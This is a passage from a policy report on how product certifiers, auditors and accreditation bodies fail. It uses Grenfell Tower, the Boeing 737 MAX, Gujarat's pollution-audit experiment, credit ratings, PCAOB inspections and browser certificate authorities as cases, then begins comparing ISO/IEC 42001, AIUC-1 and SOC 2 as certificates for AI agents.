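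Since 2023 some clothing brands have also used a different model in Pakistan, the Pakistan Accord, which is a legally binding agreement with trade unions. The brands pay for inspections of their suppliers through a shared body, which publishes the results. A factory owner can no longer pick and pay the inspector, and workers have their own way to complain.

### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread so quickly mainly because of the cladding, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core that Arconic made in France and sold as Reynobond 55 PE. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines the certificates for those panels and for two brands of insulation, and gives an unusually detailed account of how an accreditation body worked.

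UKAS had accredited BBA, the construction certifier whose accreditations it would suspend in 2026, under the ISO standard for product certifiers. It had also accredited the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which carried out large fire tests, under the standard for laboratories. Both standards suited the work, so nobody had mistaken a certificate about a company's procedures for one about a product.

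BBA certified Reynobond in January 2008. Builders could either rivet the flat panels to a frame or have them folded into trays, called cassettes, that hang on rails. Arconic had learned from French tests in December 2004 that the cassettes performed much worse in a fire, but it gave BBA fire certificates only for riveted panels. BBA did not ask for evidence on cassettes, and its certificate did not distinguish between the two forms. In 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, which installed cassettes.

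BBA was even less careful with K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan. It certified K15 in October 2008 without any test data for the claim about fire performance, and for years it accepted wording from Kingspan without checking it. At Kingspan's suggestion, the first two versions of the certificate advised designers of buildings over 18 metres tall to consult Kingspan, so designers who wanted independent assurance were referred back to the manufacturer. Local Authority Building Control, another certifier, also copied manufacturers' language into its certificates for K15 and for Celotex RS5000, the main insulation on the tower.

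The test results behind such certificates were not always reliable either. When Celotex had a wall system tested at BRE in May 2014, it added magnesium oxide boards that did not appear in the test report. The inquiry found that BRE's test hall manager knew about the boards and had advised Celotex on how to improve the wall after an earlier failure. BRE had never trained him in independence or impartiality.

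The inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived the certifiers, but concluded that robust processes at BBA would have prevented the deception. It traced BBA's failures to the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously, and thought the same conflict had probably affected other certificates.

UKAS should have noticed some of this. Its policy was to assess each of BBA's thirteen product categories at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed walls and cladding only once, in 2009. It was also supposed to witness one of BRE's large fire tests every four years. The inquiry found a record of UKAS witnessing only one in that period, in 2016.

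More visits to BBA might not have helped much, because UKAS mainly checked whether BBA had followed its own paperwork. For each type of product, BBA's staff were supposed to repeat the steps used for an earlier "Leader" certificate. Only BBA's contracts with manufacturers recorded those steps, and they listed topics such as "behaviour under fire" without explaining how to assess them. UKAS could therefore find that BBA had followed its contracts without learning whether anyone had assessed the fire risk properly.

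The assessment after the fire is more worrying, because by then UKAS knew which certificate to examine. In July 2017 its assessors required only two changes to the Reynobond certificate, both of which BBA had already identified. They did not notice that the fire evidence covered only riveted panels. The lead assessor had worked for BBA until 2012, and UKAS's one assessment of the cladding category, in 2009, had examined his work there. UKAS's policy permitted his appointment because he had left BBA more than two years earlier. The inquiry called the appointment unwise and the assessment too lenient.

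UKAS was also slow to get tougher with BRE. In 2021 an assessor wrote a critical report on the laboratory, and BRE objected. UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that too and left the criticisms for the next routine assessment. The same assessor carried out that assessment and found many faults. But by then the discussion was about BRE's current performance, and nobody had fully investigated its past work.

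The inquiry also objected that accreditation was voluntary and that UKAS had no power beyond suspending or withdrawing it. It therefore recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. The government has agreed to create the regulator but not to give it that job. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) explains that testing and certifying products would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. The worry is reasonable, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have a reason to defend it. But the government's decision leaves certification to firms that manufacturers pay, an arrangement the inquiry blamed for BBA's failures.

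Ministers want to control those firms more tightly instead. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) proposes that every British certifier and test house for construction products should need a licence from the regulator. They would have a legal duty to act in the public interest and to report suspected breaches of the law. The regulator would oversee UKAS's work on construction, and the ministry expects UKAS to make more unannounced and random inspections. If the regulator had specific concerns about a product, it could insist on assessing the product itself before anyone sold it.

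UKAS accreditation will count as evidence for a licence but will not be enough to obtain one. The value of the licence will depend on what else the regulator examines. If its staff mostly read UKAS's files, they will repeat UKAS's mistakes. The power to test products directly is more promising, because a test can reveal a dangerous panel even when the paperwork is in order. The ministry admits, though, that Britain has too few laboratories, and none for some products. Strict licensing could cause a queue like the one that followed the new rules on medical devices.

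None of these licences exists yet. The government planned to legislate between 2027 and 2029 and to start implementing the reforms in 2028 or 2029, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Key takeaways from the third Grenfell progress report*. Law360 UK's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that in October 2026, after a nine-year police investigation, prosecutors were still considering criminal charges over the fire.

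UKAS says that it has applied the lessons of the fire to its assessments, but the ministry wants more evidence that the changes have worked. In one change, UKAS, which used to consider itself bound by confidentiality when it suspended a certifier, amended its contracts to exclude cases of fraud or risks to people's health or safety. Its silence about why it suspended BBA in 2026 may therefore mean that it had found neither, but builders should not have to infer this from UKAS's contracts.

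### The Boeing 737 MAX: delegation, not accreditation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both accidents, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

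No accreditation body took part in this approval. The FAA delegates much of the certification work to a unit inside Boeing. Unlike an accredited certifier's staff, the employees in that unit worked for the manufacturer and made findings on the FAA's behalf. The case is still useful here because it shows what can happen when an overseer relies on someone else's examination.

The FAA delegates because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than government inspectors do, and because inspecting everything itself would take many more staff. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that, after the crashes, a panel of outside experts called the FAA's process effective and opposed dismantling delegation. Flying on airliners approved under delegation had become extremely safe.

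The arrangement worked badly for MCAS. Boeing let the software act on readings from a single sensor, and in 2016 made it considerably more powerful. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and investigators for the US House of Representatives concluded that the company wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

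Those employees had divided loyalties. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to the summary of the investigation in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is partisan, but they had about 600,000 pages of records to work from. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the regulations themselves allowed a dangerous aircraft, and better compliance checks would not have been enough.

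The mistake carried over into foreign approvals. Agreements with the United States let other regulators approve an American aircraft by relying largely on the FAA's findings and examining only selected points themselves. The European regulator approved the MAX less than three weeks after the FAA did. Relying on the FAA avoids a lot of duplicated work and is reasonable when the first examination is good. But it made dozens of approvals look independent when most of them rested on the same examination.

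That reliance ended after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator did so the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The European regulator then reviewed the design itself and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that reformed delegation but did not abolish it. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, restricts delegation of new and critical design features until the agency has reviewed them, and makes manufacturers disclose more about systems such as MCAS. It also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel found in 2024 that some employees still feared retaliation for raising concerns, and its members testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue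 the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, but it returned part of that work to the company in September 2025.

### Types of failure

The four cases include several faults that an outsider can look for before an accident. Some lie with the certifier, but others with the rules or the organisation that approved the certifier.

| Type of failure | Where it happened | What would make it less likely |
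|---|---|---|
| Wrong object certified | TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's system and design file but did not test the implants on sale | Testing samples taken from the market or the production line |
| Narrow scope | BBA had fire evidence for riveted panels, while Grenfell Tower had cassettes | Stating exactly which version and use the evidence covers |
| Announced visits | PIP hid its silicone, and managers in Karachi coached workers | Unannounced visits, and interviews away from managers |
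| Subcontracting | A local firm audited Ali Enterprises for RINA | Naming the firm that did the audit, and witnessing its work |
| Commercial pressure | BBA accepted its customers' wording, and Boeing employees judged Boeing's work | Separating the assessor's income and career from the result |
| Overseer that checked paperwork | UKAS checked that BBA had followed its contracts but not how it assessed fire risk | Repeating some of the technical work behind a certificate |

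These faults tend to make one another worse. Subcontracting is common and often sensible, since local auditors speak the language and know the law. It was dangerous in Karachi because the managers also knew when the auditors were coming and kept them out of parts of the building. A narrow scope does little harm if the buyer knows about it, but BBA's certificate hid how narrow the scope was.

The remedies also differ in cost. A certifier can print the name of its subcontractor or the exact version tested at almost no expense. Repeating technical work is much more expensive, and the overseer needs staff who could have done the original work. These four cases cannot separate the effect of commercial pressure from that of incompetence, so the best evidence on commercial pressure comes from experiments that compare how auditors behave when they are paid in different ways.

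### What disasters reveal about failure rates

Defenders of certification can fairly object that these cases are a biased sample, because public inquiries are held into certificates that failed, not ones that worked. Certifiers issue huge numbers of certificates, and a few disasters over several decades cannot show what share of those certificates are wrong.

For example, suppose a country has 10,000 product certificates, 200 of them are wrong, and each wrong one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a visible disaster in any year. The country can expect 0.2 disasters a year, or one every five years. Now suppose 2,000 are wrong, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. The country can still expect one disaster every five years, although the share of wrong certificates has risen from 2% to 20%.

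But a long period without a disaster is equally weak evidence that certificates are sound. British officials seem to have assumed that their fire rules were adequate because the country had not had a serious high-rise cladding fire. The Grenfell inquiry found no basis for that assumption. A new certifier that cites its clean record is making the same argument from even less experience.

The objection is also weaker when the fault lies in a procedure that many certificates share. The inquiry found that UKAS, besides overlooking one bad certificate, had missed its own schedule of assessments for years and had not examined how BBA reached its technical conclusions. Every BBA certificate in the neglected categories, including those for safe products, went through the same weak oversight. This does not give a failure rate, but it means the accreditation added little assurance for any of them.

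A failure rate for certification has to come from checks on ordinary products rather than from accidents. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the British government tested fire doors meant to resist fire for 30 minutes. Timber doors from 25 manufacturers all passed, while composite doors from several suppliers failed. The failure rate differed sharply even between these two kinds of door, so a single figure for all certification would not help a buyer much.

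SAAS's investigation covered only 17 other certified facilities in Pakistan. Even if a random sample of that size had turned up no dangerous factories, as many as about 16% of the certified facilities there could still have been dangerous, at the 95% confidence level.

Larger inspections took place in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. Clothing brands and unions signed an agreement similar to the later one in Pakistan, and by October 2014 their engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems. Many of these factories had already passed audits for their foreign customers, though most had no SA8000 certificate and not every problem was life-threatening. The figures don't measure how often certifiers fail, but they make it hard to believe that Ali Enterprises was a rare exception.

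## Who pays the certifier, who chooses it and who can remove it

In most certification markets, the company that wants a certificate chooses and pays the certifier. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland on those terms, and the maker of Grenfell Tower's cladding hired BBA. A company with a weak product can look for a certifier that is unlikely to object, and a certifier that objects too often can lose customers. Researchers have measured this pressure in several industries, once in a randomised experiment. Governments and large users have tried changing who pays, who chooses and who can remove a certifier.

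### Worked example: a strict certifier and a lax one

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of 1,000 products are sound. A strict certifier passes 95% of sound products and 10% of unsound ones. If it examined all 1,000, it would pass 760 sound products and 20 unsound ones, so a buyer could be about 97% confident that a product it certified was sound. A lax certifier passes 99% of sound products and 70% of unsound ones. Its certificate would justify only about 85% confidence, compared with 80% without any certificate.

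Now suppose the makers can choose their certifier. The makers of sound products split evenly between the two certifiers, while the makers of unsound products, who know their products are unsound, all go to the lax one.

| Certificate | Sound products passed | Unsound products passed | Chance that a certified product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, if that certifier examines everything | 760 | 20 | 97% |
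| Lax, if that certifier examines everything | 792 | 140 | 85% |
| Strict, when makers choose | 380 | 0 | 100% |
| Lax, when makers choose | 396 | 140 | 74% |
| Certifier unknown, when makers choose | 776 | 140 | 85% |

A buyer who sees only the word "certified" is about as well informed as if the strict certifier did not exist. A buyer who also knows the certifier's name and reputation is much better informed. For that buyer, a certificate from the lax certifier lowers the estimate from 80% to 74%.

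In this example, the lax certifier also gets 600 customers and the strict one 400. Real makers often don't know that their product is unsound, so they would not divide so exactly between the two. But even if only some makers of unsound products seek out the lax certifier, it gains business, and a strict certifier that wants to grow has a reason to relax its standards.

### The Gujarat experiment

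The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, it has required many of its most polluting factories to have an auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their status for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not doing all the measurements.

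Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and assigned each one an auditor, also at random. The researchers paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

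The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors, and the researchers back-checked some of those audits too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. If plants had been keeping their pollution just within the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

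The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. This was not simply because the experiment attracted more honest auditors, since some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them than at those that had.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% reduction. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Part of the average difference came from a few very dirty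 plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor who faces checks still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose their auditor. Some evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But they began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

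Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, using software that picks the auditor. J-PAL writes that the regulator integrated the tested reforms. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that it had still not introduced on-site back-checks, the part of the package that would have shown whether the other parts were working. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead.

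India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. According to TaxTMI, rules the environment ministry issued in August 2025 require registered environment auditors to be assigned at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that the rules leave gaps in who has authority over auditors and in what the public can see.

### Competition and the paying customer

Competition in Gujarat pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Where certifiers cannot compete on price, they may compete on leniency. Most American states leave vehicle-emissions tests to private firms. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

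This was not an experiment, and cars in areas with many garages may differ from cars elsewhere. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which is good evidence of how the pressure to be lenient works. The driver pays for the test and wants a pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver chooses. The study also suggests that a regulator should not fix the certification fee while letting clients choose their certifier, since certifiers would then have little except leniency to compete on.

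Competition does not always lead to misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Finding a niche is hard for a garage that tests exhausts and easier for a certifier in a difficult technical field, but the certifier's expertise will win business only if customers want an expert examination and not just a certificate.

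Changing who pays is another option. Western clothing and electronics brands often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers, and either the brand or the supplier may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

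These figures count the violations that auditors reported, and nobody checked them against the true number. Some suppliers may really have had fewer violations, because they prepared for an audit they had ordered or fixed faults found on the auditor's earlier visit. Still, the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, where the researchers did know the truth. The results on training are a reminder that an auditor with no conflict of interest can still miss violations. A brand that pays for an audit also has a stake in the result, because a bad report may leave it without a supplier mid-season.

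### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge the companies issuing the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. From 1975, American regulators used the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital a brokerage firm had to hold against its bonds. This made a high rating worth money to an issuer even if investors doubted it.

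Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into bonds and needed the top rating, triple-A, for most of each package. A few large banks controlled much of this business. They could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one whose opinion they preferred. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

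Shopping for ratings was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake that an honest analyst could have made. But Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that also point to bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing bonds made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, a pattern that an innocent modelling mistake would not produce.

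Shopping for a certifier can do harm even if every certifier is strict. In the worked example, an unsound product had a 10% chance of passing the strict certifier. If its maker could try five equally strict certifiers, each making mistakes independently, the chance of at least one pass would be 41%. The buyer would see the certificate but not hear about any refusals.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that they would charge issuers upfront, so that an agency would be paid even if the issuer then chose a rival's rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign an agency to each new bond of this kind, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Issuers still choose their agencies. Making investors pay would not remove every conflict of interest, because a fund that already owns a bond does not want it downgraded.

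### A regulator for auditors

When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from it for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002 Congress restricted such services and created an outside overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, although independent directors, not managers, must now choose them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

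UKAS charges the certifiers it assesses, while the PCAOB relies mainly on a compulsory levy on public companies and broker-dealers. The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million, as Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and others at least every three years. They re-examine parts of selected audits and look for what the PCAOB calls Part I.A deficiencies, cases in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts were correct.

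In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share with deficiencies.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
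| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk, so these rates don't represent all audits (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). They are still high for a mature profession that has had an inspector for more than twenty years. In a separate programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they chose (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

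The improvement at the Big Four is hard to interpret. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall at the four firms about once in 14,000 times. He would have expected a rate of 14% to 17% based on the earlier trend. He notes that the SEC has replaced almost all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. He concedes that this is speculation because the process is secret by law.

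Some evidence counts against his theory. The new chairman took office in February 2026, after the year in question, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reported progress at the largest firms before that. The Big Four's deficiency rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020, before rising to 26% by 2022 and staying there in 2023. The firms' work seems unlikely to have become so much worse in two years and then improved even more in the next two, so part of the movement in both directions may come from how strict the inspectors were. A buyer cannot tell from outside how much of a deficiency rate is due to the auditors and how much to the inspectors.

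Enforcement has weakened more clearly. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the fines in cases about audits came before the previous chair left in July.

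Kramer could raise his doubts only because the PCAOB has to publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. Peer evaluators of accreditation bodies publish nothing comparable. The PCAOB does withhold criticisms of a firm's general quality control for 12 months, but releases them if the firm has not dealt with them by then. PCAOB (2026) announced two such releases in September. Withholding the criticisms is sensible because it gives the firm a year to fix the problem and avoid embarrassment.

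### How browser makers remove a certifier

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. Private companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and the websites choose and pay them. The makers of browsers and operating systems, chiefly Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, decide which authorities their software trusts. If they remove an authority, visitors to websites it has certified see a security warning.

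In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose procedures PwC auditors had certified. The intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on the email of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not warn the public. At the end of August, an Iranian user noticed a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which appeared because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of the authorities Google used. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

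The Dutch government, which had also used DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations and had to replace the certificates quickly. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week at the government's request.

Symantec was a far bigger problem, because by Google's count it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That year Google caught it issuing test certificates for Google's own domains without permission. In 2017 an outside researcher found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued, and it emerged that the company had supervised some of its partners badly. Symantec objected that Google had greatly exaggerated the number of faulty certificates. Google still phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates over 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Mozilla postponed the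 last step of the phase-out in its Firefox browser because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not yet replaced their Symantec certificates.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, although no one had broken into Entrust. Google said the company had repeatedly broken the industry's rules, responded slowly and failed to keep its promises to improve. Certificates issued before the cut-off stayed valid until they expired, so customers had time to switch providers. Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

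These removals were possible partly because a handful of companies could carry them out with a software update, and because those companies had evidence. After the DigiNotar attack, Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for website certificates an authority should not have issued. Chrome has required nearly all new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018. Just as importantly, a website can usually get a replacement certificate from another authority within minutes, sometimes for free, whereas a builder who has already covered a tower in certified panels cannot replace them so quickly or cheaply.

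Browser makers also want people to keep using their browsers, and they do not depend on fees from certificate authorities. But a few of these companies now have great power over the certificate market, and one of them, Google, runs its own certificate authority. So far the public evidence against the authorities they removed has been strong, though it would be hard to stop a browser maker that removed a competitor on weak evidence.

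### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Clients can no longer shop for leniency | Needs enough qualified auditors, and removes the reward for good work |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay no longer depends on pleasing the client | Somebody has to control the pool, and can starve it |
| Back-checks | False or careless results come to light | Repeated work, and people able to do it |
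| Public registers | Buyers can tell certifiers apart and see their records | Works only if the register includes failures and somebody reads it |
| Liability | Injured people can recover money, and carelessness becomes expensive | Slow, and certifiers may refuse the work |
| Insurance | Compensation is available, and an insurer has a reason to check | Insurers need claims data that a new field lacks |

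Assigning auditors to companies works best when the auditors are interchangeable, as they nearly are when they measure soot. In a new field with three competent certifiers, a random draw could give a medical company the one that knows only finance. A certifier with guaranteed customers can also become lazy, even if it takes no bribes, so assignment needs some other check on quality.

With pooled fees, the pressure on a certifier comes from whoever sets the budget instead of from the client. Researchers raised the money for Gujarat's pool, so the plants had no charge to object to, but a permanent scheme has to charge someone. The PCAOB's levy fell by 18.4% to $306 million after the Trump administration sought to loosen regulation of the audit industry, according to Canadian Accountant. Pooled funding for AI verifiers would need protection from similar cuts.

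Back-checking one measurement in five adds only about a fifth to the cost of measuring, and back-checks catch far more than witnessed audits do. If each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat team that falsified its results at all 15 of its plants would have a 96% chance of facing at least one. A team that falsified results at only three would have a 49% chance. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but this variation is unlikely to explain a pattern of mismatches. The method is less useful where two competent people could reasonably reach different conclusions.

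A public register is probably the cheapest remedy. In the worked example, naming the certifier and its record is enough to distinguish a certificate worth 100% from one worth 74%. Certifiers would also have to report refusals and abandoned applications, because a register that listed only successes would not reveal certifier shopping. Companies will object that applications are sometimes withdrawn for innocent reasons, which is true, so the register could let them explain.

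Imposing liability suddenly can backfire. In July 2010 a new American law made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many bonds backed by loans, so that market was about to shut down, and the SEC quickly let issuers leave the ratings out. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017 to settle government claims over earlier ratings, long after investors had lost their money. A cap on damages might keep certifiers in the market, but a low cap would also give them less reason to be careful.

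Insurers can act sooner because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became UL in 1894, when electric wiring was new and setting buildings on fire. With so many fires to learn from, they could soon tell which products were causing claims. An insurer in a field with few claims has to guess, and if it sets the price too low, it may not find out for years.

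If a regulator could adopt only some of these remedies, a register and random back-checks would be the best ones to start with. Both let clients keep choosing their certifier, and together they would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to take that choice away. Someone would still need the power to remove a certifier that kept failing, since auditors under Gujarat's old system kept inventing readings despite formal penalties.

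## Certificates sold for AI agents: ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A company that sells AI agents may show its customers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate or a SOC 2 report, and some show more than one. Each is backed by different institutions. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are issued through the international accreditation system. AIUC-1 depends almost entirely on the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that owns it. SOC 2 belongs to the American accounting profession, whose main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), writes the criteria.

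| Link in the chain | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the examination | The company's procedures for managing AI | A particular agent and the controls around it | A service company's controls over its systems and data |
| Author of the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC, advised by a consortium of security executives | AICPA |
| Who examines the controls | A certifier | An audit firm that AIUC has approved | A licensed accounting firm |
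| Who attacks the agent to test it | Nobody has to | AIUC | Nobody has to |
| Who signs the result | The certifier | AIUC | The accounting firm |
| Who picks the examiner | The company | The company picks the audit firm but not the tester | The company |
| Who checks the examiner | An accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation | AIUC checks the audit firm | Another accounting firm, normally every three years |
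| Oversight above that | Accreditation bodies from other countries | No outside body | The AICPA's peer review programme and state regulators |
| What government adds | In some countries, appointment of the accreditation body | Nothing | Licences for accountants |
| Period covered | Three years, with yearly visits | Twelve months, with quarterly tests | A past date or period |

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the company

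To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must show that it manages AI systematically. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. Staff assess the risks of the company's AI systems, including the effects on people outside the company, and decide how to treat each risk. The company audits itself, and its top managers review the results. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting. The company can omit some if it justifies this in its statement of applicability.

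The certifier audits all this in two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. It first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether it works in practice.

Suppose a vendor's customer-service agent can pay refunds of up to $500 without human approval. The auditor would look for a risk assessment that considered wrongful refunds, a manager who accepted the remaining risk, and evidence that staff monitored refunds as planned. The auditor would not have to try to trick the agent into paying a wrongful refund. A vendor that knowingly accepts a high risk can still pass, because the standard lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

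ISO/IEC 42006, the supplementary standard for certifiers, is meant to keep people who know nothing about AI from doing these audits. According to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, it adds requirements on competence, impartiality, audit time and the certification process to the general rules. The rules on time may be as important as those on competence, because a certifier that wins clients on price is tempted to shorten the work, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors were.

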